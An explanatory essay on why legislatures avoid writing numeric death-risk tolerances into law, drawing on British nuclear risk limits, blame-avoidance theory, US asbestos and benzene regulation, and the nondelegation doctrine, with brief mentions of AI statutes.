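# Why legislatures avoid voting on how many deaths are acceptable, and what catastrophic AI risk changes

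## What a numeric risk tolerance is and who usually sets it

A numeric risk tolerance is a stated probability of death, or expected number of deaths, per year or per activity, that a rule treats as acceptable. Legislatures regularly pass laws that leave some people at risk of death in return for a benefit such as electricity, air travel or medicine, but they seldom write such a number into the law. If anyone sets one later, it is usually an agency. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have reopened the question because their drafters worry most about a single event that kills many people.

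Take a rule that allows some product or industry to impose on each person a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, the arithmetic is short:

340,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 per person per year = 340 expected deaths per year

"Expected" here means the average over many years. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, most years will have between about 300 and 380 deaths, and the chance of a year with none is negligible. The same rule looks harmless to any one person, whose total risk over 80 years is about 1 in 12,500. The figure of 340 assumes that everybody carries the full permitted risk, so the true number is smaller where the rule sets a ceiling and most people are well below it.

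An average doesn't show whether deaths are spread over many years or happen all at once. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills all 340 million people also comes to 340 expected deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies.

When the risk is spread evenly, as it ordinarily is, no one can name the 340 in advance. Each is a statistical life, meaning one expected death spread as small risks over many unnamed people. An identified life belongs to a known person, such as a miner whom rescuers can hear behind a rockfall. Governments will often spend more to rescue the miner than they would on a ventilation rule expected to save as many lives. Some deaths stay statistical even after they happen. For example, if radiation slightly raises the number of cancers in a large population, doctors cannot tell which patients would otherwise have stayed well.

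Now suppose the legislature leaves the number out and requires only a "reasonable" level of safety. The plants still run, and people still die at a rate that depends on the grade of the filters and how often equipment fails. If the equipment leaves a one-in-a-million risk, the 340 deaths follow whether or not the statute mentions them. Leaving the number out does change who picks it and how easily voters can see it.

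An outsider can sometimes infer the figure from a legislature's decisions. Suppose a better filter would cut the risk to one in ten million, preventing 306 of the 340 deaths, and would cost $5 billion a year, or about $16 million per death prevented. A legislature that knows of the filter and declines to require it has treated $16 million as too high a price for preventing one death, even if no member voted on that sum.

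### Four kinds of number

Laws on dangerous activities contain plenty of numbers, and most of them are not risk tolerances. It helps to keep four kinds apart.

The simplest numeric risk tolerance is a tolerated probability of death. Britain's independent nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses one in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which treats a yearly death risk above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. Multiplying the probability by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of deaths per year. A village of 1,000 people who all lived at that limit would average one death from it every ten years.

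Limits on exposure or emissions, such as a maximum radiation dose or amount of pesticide residue, are far more common than numeric risk tolerances. To work out the risk of death that such a limit allows, the reader needs a separate estimate of how much harm a given dose does. British regulations cap the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give to a member of the public at 1 millisievert a year. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that dose equates to a yearly death risk of about 5 in 100,000, which few people would guess from the limit alone.

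In July 2026, ONR proposed revising the existing principles to raise the public dose below which inspectors need not seek further improvements from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. At the same 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, the corresponding risk of death would rise fivefold, from one in a million to five in a million. ONR (2026) justifies the change in its consultation document by the doses around real sites and the accuracy of practical measurement, and gives both levels only in millisieverts.

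Some limits are expressed in terms even further removed from deaths. *Too Close To Home* (2026), an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the British test for siting a reactor, which sets benchmarks of 5,000 people per square kilometre in any one segment of the surrounding circle and 1,000 across the whole circle. The test uses a formula whose weights are based on how radioactive iodine would disperse after a hypothetical accident. According to the article, the benchmarks reflect what the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers an acceptable risk to the public, though they are stated as population densities.

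A price per life saved instead limits what an agency will spend to prevent one expected death. This price is called the value of a statistical life, and it is derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure that lowers their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Economists often infer such payments from behaviour, such as the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. The figure is not a sum that anyone has agreed to die for, or an estimate of what a particular person's life is worth. An agency that used $10 million would reject the filter in the earlier example, which costs $16 million per death prevented.

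The last kind of number is the size of event that counts as a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths in some AI statutes. This threshold determines which events a law covers, but not how likely they are allowed to be. ONR also has a threshold, 100 deaths, but combines it with a yearly probability, which makes it a risk tolerance.

Only the tolerated probability and the price per life let a voter see that someone has accepted deaths in return for something else, and each shows just one side of that trade. A probability such as "one in 10,000" shows the deaths but not what people got in return, while a price such as "$10 million" gives the rate of exchange without the number who will die. An exposure limit rests on the same trade, but finding it takes a technical conversion, and a catastrophe threshold alone contains nothing to convert.

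### Who sets the figure

Legislatures usually delegate the choice of a risk tolerance to an agency, a court, a standards body, an auditor or a company. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food across several countries. They found that in all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies then have to show that they meet it. They chose these industries for their similarity to advanced AI and looked at about three jurisdictions for each, so the finding describes a common pattern but doesn't come from a complete survey.

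The agencies' figures take different forms. Behrens and Özcan report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep the risk of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the French threshold is ten times stricter. Both thresholds limit the probability of an accident, so converting them into expected deaths requires a further estimate of how many people an accident would kill.

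American aviation sets its tolerance in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the Federal Aviation Administration's ceiling of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every twenty years on average.

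Food regulators work mainly with exposure limits, such as acceptable daily intakes of chemicals and maximum residues of pesticides. Medicines regulation is the least numerical of the four. The US Food and Drug Administration has some upper limits on rates of adverse events, but regulators in the United States, Denmark and Japan mainly judge whether each drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The tolerated risk therefore differs from drug to drug, and there is often no general figure that anyone could vote on.

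Sometimes the wording of the rules shows that the regulator decides which risks are acceptable. The UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* lists the factors that determine when a risk is "acceptable to the regulator".

### The British nuclear limits

British nuclear safety is a detailed example of delegation because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its numbers. Parliament set the standard in words, requiring employers in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 lets ONR attach conditions to a site's licence in the interests of safety. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* notes that ONR has discretion over which conditions a licence needs.

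The death-risk figures came from another agency. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety in general, developed a "tolerability of risk" framework for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries. ONR turned the framework into upper and lower limits:

| Risk | Unacceptable above (per year) | Broadly acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
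| Death of any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The first two rows give the risk to a single person. Ziosi and colleagues quote the figures for the public "per plant-year", which would be a much stricter rule for a plant with many neighbours.

Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the higher the risk, the greater the disproportion has to be. In effect, this multiplies the value of a statistical life. If an agency sets that value at $10 million, a multiplier of two raises the threshold to $20 million, so the filter would pass at $16 million per death prevented. ONR lets operators use cost-benefit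 analysis to support their case, but not as the whole case.

A plant above the upper limit may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, though ONR's inspectors should then consider action to shut down or restrict it. Below the lower limit, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable continues. That duty answers a reasonable objection to fixed numbers, that companies will reduce a risk to the permitted level and stop there. ONR also warns its inspectors against arguing over small refinements to a calculation that would bring an estimate just under a target, since they don't make the plant safer.

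The 100-death row involves other choices too. The framework's figure drew on the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station, which led to the suggestion that accidents that kill one hundred to several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. ONR expects most of those deaths to come from very low doses to very large populations, so the victims would remain statistical lives even after the accident. The count covers only the United Kingdom's population over 100 years, so it would exclude a cancer death in France.

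These figures differ in legal force. Acts of Parliament contain the phrase about reasonable practicability. The dose limits, in millisieverts, are also law, but they appear in regulations under the 1974 Act. The figures for deaths appear in guidance for inspectors, and ONR notes that the framework behind them "has no legal status". The draft new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the death-risk limits and repeats that disclaimer. It also replaces the term "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and calls the lower limit a "regulatory focus level". Behrens and Özcan describe numerical thresholds as less significant in Britain than elsewhere. That description fits the thresholds' legal force better than it fits the guidance, which contains many precise figures.

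In November 2025, a taskforce concluded in the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the Government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard for tolerable risk. It complained that regulators make overly conservative and costly decisions. Ministers then told Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the risk framework. According to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the panel was due to report by June 2026, and the Government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. In late July, the Office for Nuclear Regulation was still waiting for the panel's findings before updating its risk framework. Under these plans, ministers and experts would take over part of the agency's role, and Parliament would vote on the definition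 of "grossly disproportionate".

Legislatures usually leave numeric risk tolerances to others, partly because few legislators can estimate, as engineers can, how often a cooling system fails. But no measurement can settle how many deaths a supply of electricity is worth, a judgement Stephenson Harwood call "inherently political and philosophical". The drafting isn't difficult either. "One in 10,000 a year" is as easy to write into a statute as "1 millisievert", and the Netherlands has put probabilities into its law on flood defences. Expertise therefore doesn't fully explain why legislatures, which exist to decide political questions, so rarely decide how much risk is acceptable.

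## How a harm is traced back to a legislator's vote

Another explanation is that politicians seeking re-election care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, as Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*. A legislator with these priorities has good reason to fear a vote on how many deaths to tolerate. Well into the 1980s, political scientists had commonly assumed that members of Congress kept their seats by claiming credit, for instance for a new bridge or a tariff that protected local jobs.

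### Weaver's argument

The argument relies on negativity bias, voters' tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Suppose a bill leaves 10,000 voters slightly better off and 6,000 slightly worse off. If one in ten of the winners and one in five of the losers vote based on the bill, the sponsor gains 1,000 votes and loses 1,200, even though the bill helps more people than it hurts.

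This matters even to unselfish politicians, since someone who ran for office to make factories safer can't do it after losing the seat. The bias matters less when nearly every constituent gains, because a legislator can claim the credit. Weaver expected blame avoidance to dominate when a policy would leave one group of constituents much worse off and another much better off. Many risk standards fit that description. For example, people who live near a power plant bear most of the danger, while customers everywhere get the electricity.

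Twight's (1991) study of American asbestos policy, *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, lists eight strategies from Weaver's article. The examples in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Example from risk regulation |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | A committee chair keeps an amendment on tolerated deaths from reaching a vote. |
| Redefine the issue | Members turn a debate about how safe a dam must be into a bill for warning sirens. |
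| Throw good money after bad | Members subsidise repairs to an unsafe plant so that nobody has to close it. |
| Pass the buck | The legislature requires "adequate protection" and lets an agency choose the limit. |
| Find a scapegoat | After a chemical leak, members blame the inspectors for a weak limit. |
| Jump on the bandwagon | A member who doubts the value of a ban votes for it once it is sure to pass. |
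| Spread the blame | All parties agree to support a limit together, so none can use it against another. |
| Limit one's own discretion | The legislature ties a dose limit to whatever an international body recommends. |

The last strategy, giving up discretion, is hard to explain if politicians mainly want credit, because using that discretion could earn them some. Weaver considered this an important effect of blame avoidance, and Congress later did something similar when it let independent commissions choose which military bases to close.

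### Two votes on the same risk

Voters can punish a legislator for a loss only if they trace the loss to that legislator. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold set three conditions for this traceability. Voters must be able to perceive an effect, identify a government action that could have caused it, and see what their own legislator contributed to that action.

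Suppose an industry's emissions kill 900 people a year in each of two countries. In the first, the legislature requires "adequate protection" and an agency chooses filters that leave about 300 deaths a year. In the second, legislators write "no more than 300 deaths a year" into the statute, and the agency chooses the same filters. The same number of people die in both countries, but the second vote is much easier to use against the bill's author.

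Tracing a harm to a vote starts with identifying the effect. The victims are mostly statistical lives, so in the first country an opponent needs a study to show that the law leaves 300 people dead each year, and the industry can pay for another study with a lower estimate. In the second country the law's author has already supplied the figure, so an opponent can put it on a leaflet before anyone has died.

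The government's part in a death is also harder to establish in the first country. The agency's choice of filter, the inspectors' visits and the company's maintenance all come between the words "adequate protection" and the death. The second country has these steps too, but an opponent there can point to a clause that permits the deaths.

The legislator who wrote the first country's law voted for protection, so if 300 people die, he can say that the protection was plainly inadequate and demand that the head of the agency resign. The legislator who wrote the second country's law voted for a numerical limit on deaths. If 280 people die, the law has worked as she intended, which she will find hard to explain to a widow, and if 340 die, the limit she set has failed.

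She can fairly reply that her law prevents about 600 deaths a year, but the people it saved don't know who they are, and the 300 deaths it allows are written into the bill. She could add that a number constrains the agency far more than the word "adequate" does. The agency in the first country might have settled for filters that left 500 deaths, and the legislator who wrote that country's law would still have had an easier campaign than she did.

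Whether voters notice the deaths depends on more than the statute. Wikisum's *Arnold*, an unsigned set of student notes on the book, lists other factors: the size of an effect, its timing, its geographical concentration, and the presence of an articulate complainer such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Timing and geographical concentration make voters more likely to notice an explosion that kills 300 people in one town than 300 cancers scattered across a country over decades.

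According to the notes, legislative leaders can also break the "traceable link" between a harm and a vote by putting a risky measure into a huge omnibus bill or attaching it to an unrelated one, as Congress has done with its own pay rises. The notes describe such tactics as essential to passing gasoline rationing and oil and gas deregulation. A legislature could adopt a tolerated number of deaths in the same way, by placing it deep in a long budget bill. The theory therefore gives legislators more reason to avoid a visible vote on a number than to avoid adopting one.

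### Before and after an accident

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted methods of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials use presentational strategies to change what people think happened, for example by arguing that nobody could have foreseen an accident. Agency strategies change who is responsible, usually by delegation, which Morris Fiorina had already modelled as a way for legislators to shift blame. Policy strategies change what officials do, so that less of the result depends on their judgement. Examples include a formula that adjusts a limit automatically and a vague standard that no particular number of deaths clearly breaches.

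Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Hood distinguished in 2005 between anticipatory blame avoidance, which comes before a harmful event, and reactive blame avoidance, which comes after it. Agency and policy strategies are mostly anticipatory. A minister who transfers responsibility for reactor safety to a new body the day after a meltdown is unlikely to escape blame. By then the minister has to rely on arguments, an inquiry, a symbolic reform or the dismissal of a subordinate. Responsibility delegated before the meltdown still helps the minister afterwards, because other people can be blamed.

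Legislators leave a number out of a statute to avoid blame for harm that hasn't happened yet, but this can also lose them credit, because voters may thank the agency if deaths fall sharply. Legislators should therefore be most likely to omit the number where they expect a failure to cause more anger than a success would bring thanks.

Blame avoidance is also hard to detect when a legislator does it in advance, because it may leave nothing to observe, whereas a minister who shifts blame after a disaster does so in public. A law might omit a number for acceptable deaths because legislators feared voters, because they respected engineers' judgement, or because nobody proposed one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can compare policy areas that carry different risks of blame, or work backwards through the records of how a particular arrangement came about.

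### Asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that manufacturers valued because they resist fire. Inhaling the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and several cancers. Illness usually appears 20 to 40 years after exposure, so for a long time officials knew of a harm that few voters could connect to anything Congress did. Twight divides asbestos policy into four stages.

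At first, members of Congress openly claimed credit for protecting the asbestos industry. Congress had placed tariffs of 10 to 40 per cent on imported asbestos products, and the industry's advocates passed samples around hearing rooms for members to admire. Most policymakers had not yet recognized the signs of danger, although the Department of Labor had reported in 1918 that insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

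From about 1945 to 1969, government support for the asbestos industry continued, but less conspicuously. The government used powers from Congress to subsidise exploration for asbestos and buy much of the output for the national stockpile. Insiders acknowledged that the country had met its defence needs and that the programme's purpose was to assist the industry. Parts of the government already knew that asbestos was dangerous. The Bureau of Mines had told a company in 1932 that asbestos dust was one of the most dangerous dusts people were exposed to, yet between 1935 and 1963 the literature summaries in the bureau's yearbook mentioned no articles on the health hazards. During the Second World War, about 4.5 million people worked around asbestos in shipyards without any warning. A Navy medical commander wrote in 1941, "I am certain we are not protecting the men as we should", but the Navy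 did not require warning signs until 1973.

Regulation of asbestos began around 1970, although legislators had known since the 1940s that it caused serious harm. Knowing of the harm was not enough to make them turn to blame avoidance. Twight attributes the delay to voters' difficulty in finding out what was happening, which officials had helped to maintain. By 1970, enough time had passed for many of the wartime shipyard workers to fall ill. Some sued, newspapers and broadcasters covered the cases, and in 1973 a federal court greatly increased the liability of insulation manufacturers. In 1978, a Gallup poll found that half of Americans knew asbestos was bad for their health.

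Congress responded by delegating. In the early 1970s it passed laws that gave workplace hazards to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), dangerous goods to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and more power over air pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA's limit for asbestos in workplace air fell from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre in 1971 to 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976 and 0.2 in 1986. These look like very small quantities, but a worker breathes in 6 to 10 million cubic centimetres of air during a shift. Under the 1972 limit, that meant:

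5 fibres per cm³ × 6 to 10 million cm³ per shift = 30 to 50 million fibres per shift

The asbestos limit counted only fibres longer than 5 microns, although shorter ones, which appear to be less toxic, can still cause disease. Until 1986, the rules aimed to prevent only asbestosis, not the cancers that much lower exposures can trigger. Members of Congress could point to a limit that kept falling, even though workers could not tell from it what chance of dying it allowed.

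The EPA's 1973 rules had similar gaps. They prohibited "visible emissions" from asbestos mills and factories, although experts knew that fibres too small to see were highly toxic. They also restricted spraying asbestos for fireproofing and insulation but let builders spray it on ceilings for decoration until 1978.

The clearest example of legislators using an agency as a scapegoat involves hairdryers. A report ordered by the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1977 found asbestos in about 100 consumer products, including hand-held hairdryers, but the commission at first chose not to pursue the finding. A television station then had hairdryers tested and found asbestos in one in five. After it broadcast the results in March 1979, members of Congress summoned the commission's chairman to a hearing and berated the agency. Because Congress had delegated product safety to the commission seven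 years earlier, its members could complain about the failure as if they had no part in it.

Twight finds that by 1986 members of Congress were fully engaged in avoiding blame, while also competing for credit. Congress required the EPA to write rules on asbestos in schools and stressed the agency's estimate that 15 million pupils and 1.4 million employees used buildings that contained it. The EPA handed the drafting to a committee of interested organisations and promised to propose whatever they agreed on. A legislator could take credit for protecting children, and if the rules failed, Congress could blame the EPA and the EPA could blame the committee. Twight describes the usual course of such regulation as "first late, then inadequate, and finally perhaps excessive". Critics said that the school rules imposed huge costs on schools and often made the risks worse. They also objected to the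 EPA's 1989 ban on many asbestos products, because its cost per life saved far exceeded that of other federal programmes. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991.

The thirty-year gap between official knowledge and regulation is good evidence that knowing about a harm does not by itself make legislators act. Their motive is harder to establish. Congress passed the laws of the 1970s during a wave of environmental and safety legislation that covered much more than asbestos, so the shipyard lawsuits may have had little to do with the timing. Twight treats agency rules as evidence of what Congress wanted partly because Congress let them stand, but the White House budget office fought the EPA's product ban for years. She also accepts that the same vote can be described as avoiding blame from victims or claiming credit with them, which is reasonable but makes the theory harder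 to refute.

### Whether voters punish losses

Some of the evidence for negativity bias comes from elections. Weaver cites a 1975 article by Howard Bloom and Douglas Price, who found that American voters punished the president's party in congressional elections during recessions but did not reward it as much in good times. This supports the first step of the argument in the case of the economy, but it doesn't show how voters would treat a legislator who accepted a small risk of death on their behalf.

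Evidence from cuts to pensions and benefits gives less support to the idea that voters punish politicians for imposing losses. These cuts impose clear losses, and scholars of the welfare state long assumed that they were electorally dangerous. But *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) reports recent findings that governments were not systematically punished for them. Voters may forgive more than politicians think. Governments may also cut only when they feel safe and hide the cuts well, in which case the data show no systematic punishment because blame avoidance worked. Either way, politicians act on the danger they perceive, so a legislator may refuse to vote on an acceptable number of deaths even if no colleague has ever lost a seat over such a vote.

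Deflecting blame can also backfire. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, ran survey experiments on how people judge elected executives after a crisis. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who shifted it to others, because people thought better of their leadership. This counts against scapegoating after a crisis, at least for presidents and governors. But the finding gives a legislator little reason to vote in advance for an acceptable number of deaths, since Miller and Reeves also conclude that executives do better to avoid crises altogether.

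Legislators do seek credit for safety laws, as the schools act shows. Conditions were good for it because the public already feared asbestos, the people at risk were children, and much of the cost fell on local schools. Members could promise protection without saying how much risk would remain. Even a legislator who likes numbers has reason to choose them carefully. In the invented example, a legislator giving a speech would rather say that the bill will save 600 lives a year than that it will allow 300 deaths a year, though both statements describe the same bill.

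## Delegation to agencies as a way to shift blame

A legislator who delegates a decision gives up credit as well as blame, so delegation benefits her only if the blame she avoids outweighs the credit she loses. The political scientist Morris Fiorina made this comparison central to one explanation for delegation.

### Fiorina's comparison of credit and blame

In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why Congress so often creates an agency when it could write a law for the courts to enforce. Congress also regulates through the tax code and subsidies, although many observers regarded agencies as the natural way to regulate. One explanation he considered was that legislators want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly.

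Suppose, for illustration, that a member of Congress would get 10 units of credit and 8 units of blame if Congress wrote a safety limit into law.

| What the member does | Credit | Blame | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the limit directly | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Delegates, keeping half the credit and a fifth of the blame | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Delegates, keeping half of each | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a legislator who writes the limit herself gets 10 units of credit and 8 of blame, for a total of 2. If she delegates the decision to an agency and keeps half the credit but only a fifth of the blame, her total rises to 3.4. If she keeps half of each, it falls to 1. When she gives up half the credit, delegation benefits her only if it removes more than 5 units of blame.

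By the same arithmetic, delegation can turn a bill that a member would oppose into one she supports. If the limit would bring 8 units of credit and 10 of blame, voting for it directly would leave her at minus 2, so she would rather do nothing. Delegating on the better terms gives her 4 units of credit and 2 of blame, a gain of 2. Fiorina expected a similar pattern across Congress as a whole, with members wanting to write a rule themselves if most districts gain from it and preferring an agency if most districts lose. He therefore thought that wide support in Congress for a new agency might be a reason to doubt the benefits of the regulation.

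Delegation hides a legislator's role from some groups better than from others. Trade associations follow bills closely, so their members usually know which legislator helped them, even when an agency issues the final rule. People who live downwind of a factory are less likely to know. A legislator who leaves a strict emission limit out of a bill may therefore keep the industry's gratitude while the agency gets the neighbours' complaints.

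Fiorina also described a reason to delegate that has little to do with blame. Suppose half the members want a strict limit and half want a lax one. Each member values her own side's limit at 10, the other side's at 0, and a compromise at 4. If an agency is equally likely to choose either limit, delegating is worth 5 to each member, so they all prefer it to the compromise. This works only if members like to gamble, since a member who valued the compromise at 6 would vote for it. He examined legislators' uncertainty in a later article, *Legislator Uncertainty, Legislative Control, and the Delegation of Legislative Power* (1986).

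The blame explanation depends on how much of the credit and blame a legislator keeps after delegating, which Fiorina didn't estimate. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, notes that in laboratory experiments, people can shift responsibility even to powerless agents. Laboratory games, however, have no elections or trade associations.

### Schoenbrod's charge against Congress

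David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had earlier litigated for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group (Ginsburg, *Delegation Running Riot*), turned Fiorina's possible explanation into an accusation. In *Delegation and Democracy*, Schoenbrod (1999) argues that legislators vote for popular goals, take credit for the promised benefits, and leave an agency to announce the costs. A rival who searches a legislator's voting record at the next election finds a vote for clean air but no vote on who should pay for it. If constituents complain about the agency, the legislator can take up their case. She can even help both sides of the same dispute, because no one records this help the way they record votes.

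A statute can contain many specific commands and still leave out the difficult choice. Schoenbrod told LegBranch, a website about Congress, that this newer kind of delegation is "much worse" than the older kind. His usual example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which told the EPA to set air-quality standards that protect health with "an adequate margin of safety". That wording implies that some level of pollution is harmless. But Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief author, told a hearing in 1977 that scientists had advised that any air pollution does harm, and that Congress had assumed a safe threshold "although we knew at the time it was inaccurate" (quoted in Schoenbrod, 2019, *Consent of the Governed*).

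Muskie's admission is unusually good evidence that legislators knew people would still fall ill under any standard the EPA could set, but it is weaker evidence of their motive. They may have wanted to avoid voting on how much illness to accept, or they may have thought an impossible goal would push the agency further than a realistic one.

Schoenbrod knew the case of leaded gasoline best because he had fought over it in court. Lead from car exhausts damages children's brains. In the 1970 Act, Congress itself ordered a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars, but it left lead in fuel to the EPA. The agency issued its first schedule for reducing lead in 1973, under pressure from a lawsuit by Schoenbrod's group, and did not order a final cut of about 90 per cent until 1985. In his account, members of Congress had already taken credit for clean air and had little reason to hurry the refiners.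 He argues that if members had been forced to vote on lead, public concern would have made them reduce it years earlier.

Nobody can know what Congress would have done about lead, and its own limit on car emissions is mixed evidence. Congress was able to write a demanding number into a law on a technical subject, but it postponed the deadline in 1974 and again in 1977 after carmakers said they could not meet it. It might also have postponed a limit on lead if it had passed one in 1970.

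The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gave Congress a fast procedure for voting to repeal agencies' rules, and so an easy way to take responsibility for them. In the next eighteen months, agencies issued thousands of rules and legislators criticised many of them, but the Senate voted on only one and the House on none. Schoenbrod's view that legislators recoil from responsibility fits the later record less well, since Congress repealed 16 rules in 2017 and 2018. Agencies had issued most of these under the previous president, who belonged to the other party, so the majority risked little by repealing them.

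### The Benzene case

Congress came close to the question of acceptable deaths in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. For toxic substances, the Act requires the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The word "feasible" weakens an otherwise absolute promise, but the Act does not specify by how much.

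Benzene, an industrial chemical and a component of gasoline, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it chose the lowest level that industry could achieve and afford. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, but the five justices did not agree on a reason. Justice Stevens's plurality opinion, which had the most support among the five, held that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk" at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing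 2 per cent benzene if the odds of it being fatal were one in a thousand.

Stevens's two figures are further apart than they need to be, because one is for a single drink and the other is for regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years drinks about 128,000 of them:

128,000 drinks × 1/1,000,000,000 per drink ≈ 1/7,800 over a lifetime

On that basis, the risk that Stevens dismissed is only about eight times smaller than the one he thought might be significant. He left OSHA to decide at what point between the two a risk becomes significant, and said he was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket".

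OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. Among 1,000 workers exposed for a working lifetime, it expected about 95 extra deaths from leukaemia at the old limit and about 10 at the new one. The remaining risk was ten times Stevens's one in a thousand, but OSHA did not think a lower limit was feasible. The agency has since used one in a thousand over a working lifetime as a guide to which workplace risks are significant, although Stevens offered the figure as an illustration and Congress did not vote on it.

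Justice Rehnquist agreed that the benzene limit was invalid, but he blamed Congress. Congress had added the words "to the extent feasible" to the Act after a senator objected that an earlier draft might require workplaces free of all risk. Rehnquist called the phrase a "legislative mirage", in which each member could see whatever he wanted. In his view, Congress found it too divisive to settle whether the cost of preventing statistical deaths could ever justify allowing them, so it left the question open. He thought elected representatives had to make that choice.

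His explanation partly overlaps with blame-shifting. A vague phrase would have suited members who feared the voters, but also members who sincerely disagreed about cost and wanted some law to pass. The Court settled part of the question in a 1981 case about cotton dust. It held that "feasible" means capable of being done, so OSHA need not weigh the cost of a standard against its benefits.

### The nondelegation doctrine

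Rehnquist relied on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away the legislative power that the Constitution assigns to it. Since a 1928 tariff case, the Court has allowed Congress to delegate as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court last used the doctrine to strike down a federal law in 1935, when it invalidated parts of a New Deal statute. In 2001 it unanimously upheld the Clean Air Act's instruction to protect public health, although an appeals court had found no intelligible principle in the EPA's reading of it.

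The latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned the payments that telephone companies must make into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress set neither a rate nor a cap, and the Federal Communications Commission adjusts the payments every quarter. The challengers argued that a law raising money this way must contain a numerical limit. The Court rejected the argument 6–3 and kept the intelligible-principle test. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito.

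*Restoring Representative Government*, a 2025 Cato Institute article, argues that legislators who let the president impose tariffs can take credit for protecting domestic producers, while the president gets the blame for more expensive imports. Tariffs came before the Court again in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, and in February 2026 it held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs. The decision rested on the meaning of that law and did not change the test for delegation. If Congress does not have to set a figure for a charge on telephone companies, courts are unlikely to require it to set one for tolerated deaths.

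Schoenbrod describes the intelligible-principle test as "unenforceable mush". He once argued that Congress need not delegate legislative power at all, but he now accepts that some delegation will continue. He proposes that Congress at least state the rule that binds the public and leave an agency to apply it. For example, Congress could require that within five years no fossil-fuel power plant emits sulphur at more than half the current average rate. An agency would work out the exact limit, but members would already have voted on how much cleaner the plants must be.

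### Expertise and the cost of legislating

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, point out that if Congress had set the benzene limit in the 1970 Act, OSHA would have had little choice but to enforce it. They think legislators usually have better reasons than avoiding blame for leaving such details to an agency. They compare Congress to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Making policy in committee takes up members' time, requires expertise they may not have, and encourages them to trade favours. Delegating to an agency avoids much of this, but the agency may do something Congress doesn't want. Legislators who seek re-election will delegate until giving up more control would hurt them politically as much as doing more of the work themselves.

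This theory predicts that Congress will delegate more when a subject is complex or when the committee in charge holds different views from the rest of the chamber. It predicts less delegation when the president belongs to another party, because the president influences what agencies do. Epstein and O'Halloran tested these predictions on 257 important laws passed since the Second World War. On average, 28 per cent of a law's main provisions gave the executive discretion, but the share ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

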